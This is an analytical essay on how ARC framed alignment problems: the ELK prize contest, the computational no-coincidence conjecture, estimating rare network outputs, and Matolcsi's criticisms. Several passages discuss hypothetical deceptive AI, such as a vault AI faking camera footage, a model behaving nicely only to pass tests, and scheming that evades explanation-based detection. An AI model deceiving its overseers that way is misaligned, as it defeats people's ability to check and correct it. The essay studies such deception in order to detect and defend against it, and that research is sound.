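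One proposal is to train the predictor to use a smoother representation, such as one in which the state changes continuously over time. ARC doubted that such a representation always exists. Even where it does, a slight change in a ball's momentum can lead to an abrupt change in its position a few seconds later. ARC had not found any definition of continuity that reliably favoured the direct translator. This argument defeats the proposal as written, though it doesn't prove that no such definition exists. A reader who accepts the worst-case standard can check the argument without trusting ARC.

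### When the written problem settled a verdict

One exchange after the contest shows the worst-case standard working well. Some entrants wanted to penalise reporters whose inner workings would help another model predict what people believe. ARC answered that training might produce a scrambled human simulator, which still gives human answers but is useless for anything else. Its extreme example was indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic method of rewriting a program so that it behaves the same but its code reveals almost nothing about how it works.

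In the LessWrong discussion of ARC's results, a commenter objected that this kind of scrambling takes absurd amounts of computation, quoting an estimate of about 10²⁷ years to scramble a circuit that multiplies two-bit numbers. An ARC researcher replied that scrambling should multiply the computation only by some fixed factor, whereas the direct translator could need any number of times more computation than the human simulator. The commenter conceded that this was enough for a contest about methods with no conceivable way to fail, but still expected that in practice another network could learn to read the scrambled reporter. The precise problem statement let them agree on the verdict even though they still disagreed about what real systems would do.

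In other cases ARC's judges had less guidance. Some entrants penalised reporters for reading too many of the predictor's activations. The ELK report had already explained that a similar penalty could fail because a reporter sometimes needs fewer activations to work out what people will believe than what is true. The new proposals failed in nearly the same way, but the details differed, and ARC found it "a little bit ambiguous" whether they deserved prizes. Luckily, most of these entries had other ingredients that required a more complicated counterexample.

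ARC was also unsure about one of its own counterexamples. Two prize-winning entries proposed compressing the predictor's state until a reporter could still answer questions but could no longer work out what people would see. ARC's counterexample was a compressor that itself simulates people. The simplest version would have to enumerate every possible world, and ARC acknowledged that it was unclear whether the method was computationally feasible. The proposal is broken under the rule that a failure story stands until somebody disproves it, but someone who expects the breaker to prove that a case is possible could reasonably call it unbroken.

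The longest public dispute concerned an entrant's fifth proposal, which had received an honourable mention. It proposed training a model to generate the predictor's activations from a question and an answer. The answer to a new question would be the one that made the predictor's actual activations most likely. The entrant argued that training would favour honesty, because going straight from the word "diamond" to the representation of a diamond takes less computation than working out every situation in which a person would say "diamond". ARC had grouped the proposal with those that steganography defeats, and the entrant explained why hidden codes would only make this model's predictions worse.

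The judge replied that he might have misunderstood, and asked for pseudocode or another precise description. Several messages later, he realised that he had been looking at the entrant's second submission, not the fifth. He agreed that the fifth seemed more promising than the proposals that steganography defeats. He sketched a different counterexample, in which the model fills in the fake video before filling in what actually happened, detects that someone has tampered with the camera, and stops treating the human answer as correct. He called this "not yet a formal description" and said he would think about it more.

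A precise problem doesn't make the proposed answers precise. In this dispute, the judge and the entrant understood ELK in the same way, but details that the entrant had left open, such as what type of model to train, could completely change how the proposal behaved. These public disputes also weren't about the meaning of "know", although ELK has no definition of it. In the discussion of the original report, an ARC researcher had said he was comfortable using notions without precise definitions, such as "no ambiguity", to judge counterexamples as long as the counterexamples weren't borderline cases. The contest supports him, since ARC's counterexamples involve reporters that are plainly wrong about things like a stolen diamond.

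### What ARC learned about its entrants

ARC was pleasantly surprised by the number and quality of the entries, and some contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to it. Most, however, explored approaches that ARC had also considered, and the entrants converged more than it had expected. ARC admitted that it made many fuzzy judgement calls and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. It had no time to correct mistakes, and warned that not winning a prize wasn't a consistent sign of a proposal's value.

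Many entrants independently reached ideas that ARC had found itself, which is good evidence that they understood the problem. ARC's write-up groups the submissions by counterexample, and the main groups cover about 90% of them. But ARC had also steered entrants towards these ideas. The ELK report contains a long series of strategies to imitate, and in the contest rules ARC advised entrants that better training data would probably not be enough and that they should look inside the model. The entries might therefore also be similar because everyone had learned to look in the same places.

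Some people missed the point. Many entrants proposed AI assistants that would help people label the data, which the ELK report had already discussed at length, and others proposed additional sensors. After the results came out, a commenter asked ARC whether anyone had thought of putting a lava lamp and a clock in front of the camera to catch a looped video. This would stop a thief with a recording, but not a system that can predict and fake the lamp as well. One reader reported that the robber in the story had confused a discussion group, because he seemed to be the adversary when the real concern was the AI. The vivid example probably helped many more people than it confused, but nobody measured this.

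### One entrant's review

Someone who entered the contest soon after moving to Berkeley to learn about AI safety later reviewed the ELK report on LessWrong. The reviewer got the most value from seeing the builder–breaker method in action. Working through the failures also made it clearer why a training strategy might produce a dishonest model. Many junior researchers used the contest as their first chance to find out whether theoretical work suited them. In January and February 2022, people in Berkeley discussed their strategies over meals and at weekend retreats. A friend whom the reviewer invited to work on ELK moved to Berkeley and later took a research position at Anthropic.

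The reviewer mainly complained that the report was long and dense and lacked context. People kept asking whether ELK was the whole alignment problem, how anyone would obtain the predictor safely, and whether the reporter would need to be superintelligent. The reviewer also found the argument for the worst-case standard unconvincing, and would have preferred to rank strategies by how much each lowers the chance of misalignment. The reviewer had some sympathy with the worry that so much shared attention had reduced independent thinking about alignment.

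One account like this can show that certain benefits and confusions existed, but not how common they were. The reviewer lived where enthusiasm for ELK was probably greatest, and people who gave up partway through are unlikely to write reviews. The estimate that at least 100 people engaged with ELK, and quite plausibly more than 500, is only a guess. The complaints are still informative because they concern a part of the statement that the contest didn't test. Readers could learn what would count as a counterexample and still not know what purpose a solution would serve.

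### Clarity without a verdict on importance

The contest is fairly strong evidence that ELK was clear enough to work on. Dozens of people produced strategies that survived every counterexample on ARC's list, and ARC could usually name a specific new case that broke them. But ARC also answered questions, gave feedback on outlines and added counterexamples during the contest, so the written statement alone would probably have done worse. A proper test would have people outside ARC judge the same entries separately and measure how often they agreed. ARC did not report doing this.

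The contest provides much less evidence about whether ELK is important. ARC had decided that it was before offering any money, and no entrant could lose a prize for assuming the same. People may have entered because they thought ELK was central to alignment, but they could also have wanted the money, a job at ARC or an enjoyable puzzle. A well-written puzzle with no bearing on AI safety might have attracted just as many entries for $274,000. Some critics doubted that ELK addressed the hard part of alignment, and they could have accepted all of ARC's verdicts on the entries without changing their minds.

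## How can a reader tell whether a formulation captures the original worry?

A formulation captures the original worry if solving the problem as written would help with that worry and a proof that no solution exists would be bad news. A reader needs to check both because the problem could turn out either way.

A problem statement can pass one of these tests and fail the other. The worry behind ELK is that people can't get honest answers from a model about things they can't check, and there are several ways to state this worry as a precise problem.

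| Problem as written | Would a solution help? | Would impossibility be bad news? |
|---|---|---|
| Train a reporter that is honest in every possible case | Yes. It would work in whatever case turns out to be real | Not necessarily. The case that defeats a strategy may never arise |
| Train a reporter that is right whenever people can check | Very little. The human simulator manages this too | Yes. If even easy questions are out of reach, harder ones probably are as well |

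ELK's worst-case standard produces the first kind of problem. A strategy that works in all cases works in the real one, as long as the setting covers it, but an impossibility proof needs only one bad case for each strategy, and that case may not be the real one. Turing's proof that no general method solves the decision problem was limited in the same way, since Löwenheim's method still works for one-place predicates. A stricter requirement makes a solution more valuable but a proof of impossibility less informative. A problem that passed both tests perfectly would require exactly what the worry requires, and nobody can confirm that without first stating the worry precisely. A reader can still imagine the likely answers and consider what each would change.

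ARC's computational no-coincidence conjecture is a good case to practise on, because ARC explained which earlier versions it discarded and what it might conclude if the conjecture were false.

### From Gowers's principle to a conjecture

After ELK, ARC began looking for ways to explain why a neural network behaves as it does. In the SmartVault, such an explanation might reveal that a predicted video shows a diamond for an unusual reason, such as a tampered camera. The plan depends on such explanations existing. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), by Eric Neyman, states the belief that they exist in a form that could turn out to be false. ARC had formulated this statement in 2023.

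The idea comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who asked why mathematicians are often confident about things they haven't proved. Most believe, for example, that every digit appears equally often in π. If 3 made up 11% of the digits instead of 10%, they would expect somebody to find out why. Gowers's principle is that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason, though it may fall short of a proof. ARC found that some researchers shared this intuition and others didn't, and that it was hard to argue about when stated so informally.

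ARC therefore looked for outrageous coincidences in circuits. A Boolean circuit passes a string of bits through a series of simple gates and outputs another string. It is reversible if every gate is one-to-one, meaning different inputs always give different outputs. ARC's circuits have 3n input bits and 3n output bits. To make a random one, ARC suggests stacking n² layers of n gates each and connecting them at random. Each gate has three input bits and three output bits, and is chosen at random from the 8! = 40,320 one-to-one functions on three bits.

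The coincidence is called property P. A circuit has it if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. For n = 20, about a trillion inputs (2⁴⁰) end in twenty zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle, each of these has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of giving an output that ends in twenty zeros, so about a million of them should. The chance that none does is roughly e^(−2ⁿ), or about 10^(−455,000).

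Even a property this unlikely could arise by chance if there were enough circuits. Jacob Hilton, an ARC researcher, made this point to someone who objected that many mathematical facts are true for no particular reason. Ten bits can specify 1,024 possibilities, so an event with a 1% chance should happen about ten times among them and needs no explanation. But property P is so unlikely that chance shouldn't produce it in any circuit. For n = 20, ARC's recipe allows fewer than 10^(70,000) circuits, far too few to expect even one to have P by chance.

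Some circuits do have property P. The simplest flips every bit, so an input that ends in twenty zeros gives an output that ends in twenty ones. Here the reason is obvious from the circuit's structure. The conjecture is that every circuit with property P has some such structure, and that a short message can point it out. In ARC's formal version, there is a verifier V that receives a circuit C and an advice string π (here just a label, not the number). V runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, and it must meet two conditions:

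1. For every circuit with property P, some advice string of polynomial length makes V accept.
2. For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice string makes V accept.

The advice string represents the explanation. It doesn't have to prove that the circuit has property P, because V may accept some circuits that lack P.

### Why 99%?

One bad input is enough to show that a circuit lacks property P, but showing that a circuit has it requires ruling out all 2²ⁿ candidates. Complexity theorists put yes-or-no questions in the class NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and in coNP if every "no" does. Whether a circuit has property P is therefore a coNP question.

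Deciding whether a circuit has property P is also as hard as any question in coNP. Given an ordinary circuit D with n input bits and one output bit, one can build a reversible circuit on three n-bit blocks, x, y and z, that changes nothing if D(x) = 1 and flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0. An input whose last block is all zeros keeps those zeros if and only if D(x) = 1, so the new circuit has property P exactly when D never outputs 1. Deciding whether a circuit ever outputs 1 is a standard hard problem.

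Suppose V had to reject every circuit without property P. Advice that made V accept would then be a short proof that the circuit has the property. The construction above would extend this to short proofs for every coNP question, so NP would equal coNP. The reverse also holds, so with 100% in place of 99% the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which ARC and most complexity theorists think is false.

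With 99%, V only has to detect an unusual feature that might cause a circuit to have property P. For example, it could accept any circuit with very odd proportions of the different gates. Other circuits leave their first n bits unchanged and thoroughly scramble the other 2n. Each of these has property P with a probability of about 1/e, or 37%, and V may be unable to identify which ones do. V can accept them all because they make up a tiny fraction of random circuits.

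The 99% figure is arbitrary. An ARC researcher called it a lazy choice and suspected that "all but an exponentially small fraction" would also work. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, a post from March 2025, argues that, given one extra assumption, 99% can be raised to any figure below 100%. The method runs V repeatedly. V accepts every circuit with property P and also, wrongly, up to 1% of the rest. The method translates any circuit C into a new circuit that lacks property P exactly when V wrongly accepts C, and then runs V on the new circuit. A circuit that has property P passes both runs, while one that V wrongly accepted the first time may be rejected on the second.

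The extra assumption is roughly that each round catches at least a fixed fraction δ of the mistakes. After m rounds, the error rate is then at most 0.01 × (1 − δ)ᵐ. If δ is 10%, 88 rounds bring it below one in a million, though the advice may become enormously long. But the translated circuits might all share whatever structure caused V's mistakes, and then further rounds would catch nothing. If the assumption holds, it is reassuring about faithfulness, because Gowers's principle doesn't mention 99% and a good formal version shouldn't depend on that figure. But a stronger conjecture is harder to believe, and the post's author leaned towards thinking the conjecture false.

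### Looking for a cheap solution

The 99% condition and property P only make sense in light of the versions that ARC rejected. In the first version that used circuits, each circuit had a single output bit, and the coincidence was that it output 1 for every input. A verifier can check for this without any advice by running the circuit on twenty inputs and accepting if every output is 1. A circuit with the coincidence always passes, while a random function passes about once in a million tries. The conjecture would have been true only because sampling works, so proving it would have revealed nothing about explanations.

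ARC next tried circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits, where the coincidence was that the circuit never outputs all zeros. Sampling is useless here, because even a random function outputs all zeros only about once in 2ⁿ tries. Both versions were also flawed because ordinary random circuits don't behave like random functions. Deep ones mostly give the same output whatever the input, so "always outputs 1" is no coincidence. ARC settled on random reversible circuits because they seem to behave much more like random shuffles.

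Before it turned to circuits, ARC considered counting triangles in random networks of points and lines. Each network has three groups of n points, and each possible line between points in different groups is present with a probability of about 1/√n. A typical network has around n^1.5 triangles, and one with far more, at least around n^1.75, counts as a coincidence. The verifier has to run in linear time, since with polynomial time it could just count the triangles. ARC proved this version, and two other people extended the proof to polygons and to the permanent of a matrix. ARC concluded that these settings were too simple to produce an interesting principle.

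Even the final version can become trivial with a smaller set of gates. A commenter pointed out that some authors build reversible circuits entirely from Toffoli gates, which flip one bit when two others are both 1. Such a circuit maps all zeros to all zeros, so it can never have property P, and a verifier that rejects everything meets both conditions. ARC avoids this by allowing all 40,320 gates, but a reader who skipped the footnote could easily have missed why that matters.

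*Competing with sampling* (2025) describes ARC's next problem. An algorithm receives a network and an explanation of its structure, and must estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling would in the same time. The first draft allowed a different trivial solution, in which the explanation contained the answer. ARC fixed this by requiring one explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network, too many for a short explanation to list the answers.

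These examples suggest a test for any formulation. Before working hard on the problem, a reader can look for the laziest solution that satisfies the wording, such as testing a few cases, giving the same verdict every time, or building in the answer. If such a solution exists and the reader learns nothing from it, the wording is wrong. Sceptics can help with this test because it doesn't require a view on whether the original worry is reasonable.

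Failing to find a trivial solution is weaker evidence that a formulation captures the worry. ARC acknowledges that a clever sampling method might still make the conjecture trivial, and says it would then revise the wording. That is sensible, but an informal belief is hard to refute if its formal version can always change. Neyman also thinks an unsatisfying reason is more likely to make the conjecture true than false, and notes that the advice might not describe a circuit's structure. If he is right, a refutation would be more informative than a proof.

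### Does it say anything about neural networks?

ARC cares about the conjecture because a trained network gets a surprisingly low loss on its training data, far lower than a random network would. If every surprising fact about a computation has an explanation, this one should too. ARC says a refutation might make it lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense and look for another research direction.

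One commenter objected that ARC should show that the conjecture implies the result it wants for neural networks, or is even equivalent to it. This is a fair demand that ARC hasn't met. The commenter also sketched a version for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, in which the coincidence is that a transformer gets a low average loss when predicting text from some known random process. A verifier should recognise such transformers with the help of advice. The commenter thought that testing the transformer on a few texts wouldn't be enough, because a low average allows some bad results. But a modest random sample estimates an average quite well, so this version, like ARC's first one, seems solvable with a little sampling. Sampling works better as the statement gets closer to what ARC wants to explain. *Competing with sampling* responds by requiring an algorithm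 to match the accuracy of sampling. It then also has to require that the algorithm be "mechanistic", a word ARC hasn't formally defined but which roughly means that the algorithm works from the network's structure without assuming that unseen cases resemble seen ones.

The conjecture also implies only that explanations exist. A circuit scrambled by the cryptographic method that ARC used against some ELK prize entries might still have a short explanation, such as the original circuit and a record of the scrambling, but someone with only the scrambled circuit would have no realistic way to find it. ARC admits that just knowing an explanation exists is not very useful. It therefore proposed a variant in which a second algorithm tracks the network's training and builds the explanation as it goes, in about the time the training takes. This variant, which is also a conjecture, is ARC's main link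 between the principle and trained networks.

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC that year, considers it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but gives less than even odds that finding them for neural networks is practical. A proof of the no-coincidence conjecture would therefore support the belief he already holds with confidence, without making it more likely that the explanations can be found in practice.

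Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, expect an answer to the conjecture to bear on whether AI models can be interpreted. If the conjecture is true and someone finds an accurate verifier, they would take this as evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure and that interpreting AI models is feasible. If it is false, they would take this as evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common, and would expect to find them inside AI models.

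The second inference needs more support, because the first condition covers every circuit with property P. A few circuits of each size that no short message can explain would therefore refute the conjecture. Such circuits could be extraordinarily rare, and gradient descent might never produce anything like them. Other worst-case statements have the same weakness. A refutation would be more worrying if it included a method for constructing such circuits, and more worrying still if that method resembled training.

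### A version for random networks

Dunbar and Aaronson's main result brings the conjecture a step closer to AI. Calling a network's behaviour an outrageous coincidence requires knowing how random networks behave, and the calculation for property P relies on different inputs giving nearly independent outputs. Dunbar and Aaronson worked out when this holds for very wide networks with random weights. The activation function, which each neuron applies to the sum of its inputs, must be nonlinear and must average to zero when its input follows a standard bell curve.

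If a network's activation function doesn't average to zero, it shifts the neurons in the same direction for two unrelated inputs, and the results become correlated. The common function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, raises the correlation from 0 to 1/π, or about 0.32, in a single layer. More layers push it towards 1, until the network treats almost all inputs alike. The function tanh does average to zero, and with it the correlation shrinks exponentially as the network gets deeper. ReLU also works if one subtracts about 0.4 from its output.

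Dunbar and Aaronson state a conjecture about random tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs, where each input is either −1 or 1. It requires a verifier that accepts every network with a certain coincidence, that no input makes all the outputs negative, and rejects 99% of random networks. They take no position on whether the conjecture is true, but the wording seems to contain a slip. There are 2ⁿ possible inputs, and each makes all n outputs negative with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so on average this happens for one input per network. If the outputs are nearly independent, it never happens in about 1/e, or 37%, of random networks. The verifier would have to accept all of these, so it could not also reject 99% of random networks.

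The conjecture as written is then false for a reason that has nothing to do with explanations. ARC's version avoids this because it has 2²ⁿ relevant inputs, not 2ⁿ. The conjecture is probably easy to repair. For example, the coincidence would be extremely rare again if it involved only half of the outputs. The theorem about activation functions is unaffected. But a reader who took the refutation at face value would draw the wrong lesson about AI models, and a few lines of arithmetic can prevent that.

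### Waiting for an answer

ARC's original conjecture still appears to be open, and it may stay that way. If NP = coNP, then even the 100% version is true, so refuting the conjecture would prove that NP ≠ coNP. That would also prove P ≠ NP, where P is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, not property P. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* concludes that a refutation should be rather hard to find.

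ARC suspects that, if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute it, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has property P by chance. ARC still thinks people could find a specific verifier that probably works. The conjecture is precise enough that everyone would recognise a valid proof, but the evidence will probably consist of candidate verifiers and attempts to fool them.

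So far there is little evidence that ARC's formulation captures the original worry. ARC generated small random circuits with property P and found that the reason they had it was obvious on inspection, which is weak evidence about large ones. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an ARC researcher writes that ARC doesn't have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand". He would regard continued failure on simple examples as a huge red flag. This commitment is more useful than a promise to react to a refutation, because failure on simple examples could become clear within a few years.

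### Solved as written

The difference between a problem's wording and its purpose matters more now that AI systems solve many open problems in mathematics. For example, the Jacobian conjecture concerns functions built from polynomials. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a function stretches or shrinks space around each point, and the conjecture was that the function is reversible if this number is the same everywhere and not zero. In 2026, an AI system found a counterexample in three dimensions. Its determinant is always −2, but it sends several points to the same place, so it can't be reversed (Monash Lens, *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, 2026).

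The counterexample is short enough for a social media post, and mathematicians could check it easily. It settles the conjecture for every dimension above two, but the original question, which was about two dimensions, remains open. The problem was not misworded and the refutation is a real result, but it disappointed some people who hoped to learn why such functions are or aren't reversible. In Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, the mathematician Andrew Blumberg says that it mostly shows that there are "a lot of polynomials", and compares it to receiving a stone tablet with the message that cancer can be cured. The same could happen to an alignment problem. If an AI system found one strange circuit that refuted ARC's conjecture, the question would be closed as written, but people might know no more than before about the networks they wanted to explain.

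Computer-checked proofs don't remove this risk, because a proof checker establishes only that a proof is valid for the formal statement someone typed in. Checking does catch some mistakes. For instance, ARC writes in its footnote about the circuit D that the new circuit has property P if and only if D is "satisfiable", meaning that D outputs 1 for some input. The correct word is "unsatisfiable". Anyone who tried to prove the footnote's version with a checker would fail and soon find the error.

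But suppose somebody typed the whole conjecture into a proof checker and defined random circuits using only Toffoli gates. The checker would accept the one-line proof with the verifier that rejects everything, and the proof would be correct. To catch this, people have to read the definitions. They can also ask for proofs of a few simple facts that ought to be true, for example that the circuit flipping every bit has property P. This would expose the error, because nobody could build that circuit with only Toffoli gates.

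## How can anyone tell in advance whether a stated problem is tractable?

At the start of the ELK report, Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that they would make significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards a clear understanding of why the problem is hard. They saw little reason to think they were stuck, because nobody had thoroughly explored some of the simplest approaches. Christiano also estimated a roughly 50% chance that ELK has a worst-case solution and a roughly 25% chance of a major advance within a year.

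No one had found a solution by the end of 2022, and ARC was still looking for one in 2026. This one miss is very weak evidence about the forecaster's skill, because an event with a 25% chance should fail to happen three times out of four. The hope for significant progress is even harder to score, because it had no threshold and a failure that taught ARC something could also count as progress.

The prize contest was better evidence about whether the problem was tractable. One reason for optimism had been that some approaches were unexplored, and the 197 proposals weakened that reason. When many people work separately and most reach the same few dead ends, the problem is probably hard and not just neglected, even if ARC's hints steered some of them there.

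ARC's next forecast was easier to check because it dealt with separate steps. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides the plan that followed the ELK report into three challenges: formally defining what counts as an explanation, finding explanations for important model behaviours, and checking whether a particular instance of a behaviour happens because of a given explanation. The author had some intuition about why the first and third should be possible, expected significant progress within six months, and named the second as the likely main risk.

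In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Mike Winer reports that nobody has managed to turn the third step into a well-defined conjecture. He can't explain how the step would work and doesn't think anyone else at ARC can either. A step may look manageable partly because nobody has yet had to state it precisely.

### Estimates that assume independence

The first problem ARC put in ELK's place was to formalise a common kind of mathematical reasoning. Mathematicians often estimate a quantity by presuming that two things are unrelated until somebody gives a reason to think otherwise. ARC's 2022 paper *Formalizing the presumption of independence* poses the problem of finding a general method for making and revising such estimates. In an interview with Filan (2023), the ARC researcher Mark Xu discussed the hope that such a method would let people define mathematically when something strange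 is happening inside a neural network.

*Competing with sampling* contains a small example. A circuit outputs 1 when x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and x₂ and x₃ are also both 1, and each input is set by a fair coin toss. Each pair has a 1/4 chance of being both 1, so presuming that the pairs are independent gives an estimate of 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 for the chance that the circuit outputs 1. But x₂ appears in both pairs, and once somebody points this out, the estimate rises to 1/8, the chance that all three inputs are 1. The remark about x₂ is a small explanation, and the formal problem is to say how any such remark should change an estimate.

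ELK would involve explaining a model's behaviour. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), former ARC researcher David Matolcsi considers the general problem of formalising heuristic arguments frighteningly hard. Mathematicians have long used such arguments, but nobody has created a formal language for them as they have for proofs. He reports that ARC set the general project aside to concentrate on the parts that matter most for neural networks.

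### Two uses for explanations

ARC had two main uses in mind, of which mechanistic anomaly detection is closer to ELK. People would first obtain an explanation of why the predicted video shows a diamond in the training cases, then check whether the same explanation accounts for the video in a new case. If the camera shows a diamond because someone has tampered with it, the explanation should fail, which would raise an alarm.

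This requires less than ELK does, because the detector doesn't have to answer questions in human terms, so nobody needs to translate between the model's concepts and human ones. But harmless events can also be unusual, so the detector might flag a legitimate but novel way of stopping a robber. A commenter who works on ARC's agenda named false positives as one of the objections that worried him most. By 2026 the detection problem had mostly been set aside, and Winer listed it as an optional part of ARC's plan.

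The other use is low probability estimation, which means estimating how often a model will produce some rare output, even one that never appears in testing. *Competing with sampling* describes a hypothetical catastrophe that happens only when three conditions hold together, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Estimating the risk by running the model would take roughly 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who understood the system well enough to know that the conditions were independent could estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results. An ARC researcher's talk, *Low probability estimation*, reports that methods that use a network's internals beat naive sampling at this sort of task.

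The connection to ELK is weaker here. The method needs a way to decide whether an output is catastrophic, and ARC proposes a careful but slow AI detector. A model smarter than the detector could fool it, much as the SmartVault could fool its owner's camera. ARC hopes to deal with this through anomaly detection, so the original difficulty now lies in that part of the plan, on which ARC is doing little work.

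### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC adopted the more measurable goal of matching sampling when estimating a network's average output. It calls the belief that a good explanation always makes this possible the matching sampling principle. Let Mθ be a network with parameters θ that takes a question c and a random input x and outputs a number. The principle then has this form:

- For every architecture M there is an estimator G, such that
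- for all parameters θ there is an explanation π, no longer than a constant multiple of θ's length, such that
- for every tolerance ε > 0, the estimator meets three conditions:
  1. It runs in time O(Time(Mθ)/ε²).
  2. E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[Mθ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x(Mθ(c, x))].
  3. It is mechanistic.

E_c and E_x are averages over random questions and inputs, and Var_x measures how much the output varies between inputs. The first condition gives the estimator about as much time as 1/ε² runs of the network. The second requires its average squared error to be no larger than the error from averaging that many runs.

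Suppose a network outputs only 0 or 1, and a simple heuristic argument gives an average output of 0.5 when the true average is 0.49. Sampling has a typical error of about 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of runs.

| Runs (1/ε²) | Typical sampling error | Is an estimate of 0.5 accurate enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | Yes |
| 2,500 | 0.01 | Only just |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | No |

With a budget of 10,000 runs, the estimator has to account for the missing 0.01, and ARC is betting that an explanation can always help it do so. Parts of the network might share inputs, as in the small circuit above. Or the answer might depend only on the first 10 bits of the input and happen to be 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. Given an explanation that shows the other bits are irrelevant, the estimator could check all 1,024 cases and get the exact average, whereas 1,024 random runs would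 typically be off by about 0.016.

Winer explains the third condition, the informal one, with a function that is +1 for numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for the rest. The aim is to find its average over the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of them and the values add up to 40. A sampler would estimate the average as 40/1,000 = 0.04. A mechanistic estimator may instead presume that the values average zero and are unrelated to each other. It then infers nothing about the unchecked values from the 1,000 checked ones, and estimates the average as 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. This estimate can be badly wrong if the presumption is false, but ARC expects that some further argument would then expose the mistake.

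ARC wants algorithms that never assume unseen cases resemble seen ones, because a deceptive model could behave well on every input that anyone tests, and sampling assumes that behaviour is representative. But this restriction is a rule of thumb, and ARC's researchers use their own judgement to decide which algorithms follow it.

### What ARC has solved so far

The principle gave ARC smaller problems to work on, and some of them proved tractable. By the end of 2025, ARC had mechanistic algorithms that compete with sampling for several random mathematical objects. One estimates the probability that a random direction lies on the chosen side of every plane in a random set. Another estimates how often random inputs satisfy a random logical formula.

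The main published result concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that estimates a random MLP's average output from its weights, without running the network. The inputs follow a standard bell curve. The algorithm uses this known distribution to approximate the distribution of the first layer's outputs, then uses that to approximate the second layer's, and so on through the last layer.

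It summarises each distribution by its cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants are all zero for a bell curve, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one. Tracking more orders gives a better estimate but takes longer.

For networks of width n, sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a typical error of about ε. Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm needs time proportional to n/ε², as long as ε is no larger than about 1/n. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers and covers only polynomial activation functions. In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256 and four hidden layers, the method beat sampling across compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026)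 adds that the method often took longer to run than sampling, because ARC had not seriously tried to optimise it for real hardware.

The rare-event results matter more for ARC's purposes. An event with a chance of one in 100 million will probably not appear in a million runs. Using about as much computation as a million runs, ARC's method sometimes estimated such probabilities to within 30%.

Depth is a weak point for the algorithm. In 2026 ARC and AIcrowd, a company that runs machine-learning competitions, invited outsiders to improve on it (ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). Entrants could use any method, though ARC strongly expected the best possible ones to be mechanistic. The first main phase used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and the best methods tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation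 Challenge is live*. The organisers then switched to networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep to make ARC's approach more competitive.

Wu and colleagues conjecture that their squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers and K is the highest order of cumulant. L/n was 1/64 in their main experiment, 1/8 in the first phase of the contest and 1/64 again in the second. Returning to 1/64 makes sense for a contest meant to produce better mechanistic methods, but the first phase better shows how far the existing method extends, and the method performed poorly there. The matching sampling principle is only that a suitable mechanistic method exists, so this result doesn't refute it.

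All these networks are also untrained. ARC compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, where the inductive step would be to update the estimate after each step of training. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, so an algorithm that tracks only the low orders may miss them. In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained, but had not solved even that case.

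### Matolcsi's objections and ARC's reply

Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of its plan. He had volunteered to describe the agenda publicly, but after more than a year he still couldn't explain it in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Xu. ARC supported his writing and recommended the resulting posts, *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*. His difficulty is evidence about tractability. If a full-time colleague can't work out why the founders expect a plan to work, an outside reader has little chance of checking their optimism.

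Matolcsi worried most about what he calls empirical regularities. The language model GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training data did, and nothing inside the network explains why a man of that name became president. Any explanation of the model has to take some facts like this as given. But if we also take as given that "the model behaves nicely when asked to", the explanation won't reveal when a model behaves nicely only to pass its tests. Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which facts can be taken as given.

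In 2025, ARC proposed using an optimisation process to select what most needed explaining within a fixed computing budget. Matolcsi replied with the example of a model that knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two. A search for explanations might waste its budget rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity and never reach the part of the model that is scheming. One commenter argued that ordinary training already solves a similar problem, since networks learn which facts to memorise and which to derive without anyone specifying this. Matolcsi accepted that this works for training, but training rewards only good performance, and the search for explanations would also have to uncover scheming when doing so did not improve the model's performance.

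Explanations that appeal to goals raise a further problem. People rarely know how food gets to the shops, but they expect it to be there because competent staff want to stock it. Someone might likewise explain why the SmartVault's camera shows a diamond by saying that a competent AI wants it to. That explanation would be true whether the AI protected the diamond or faked the picture.

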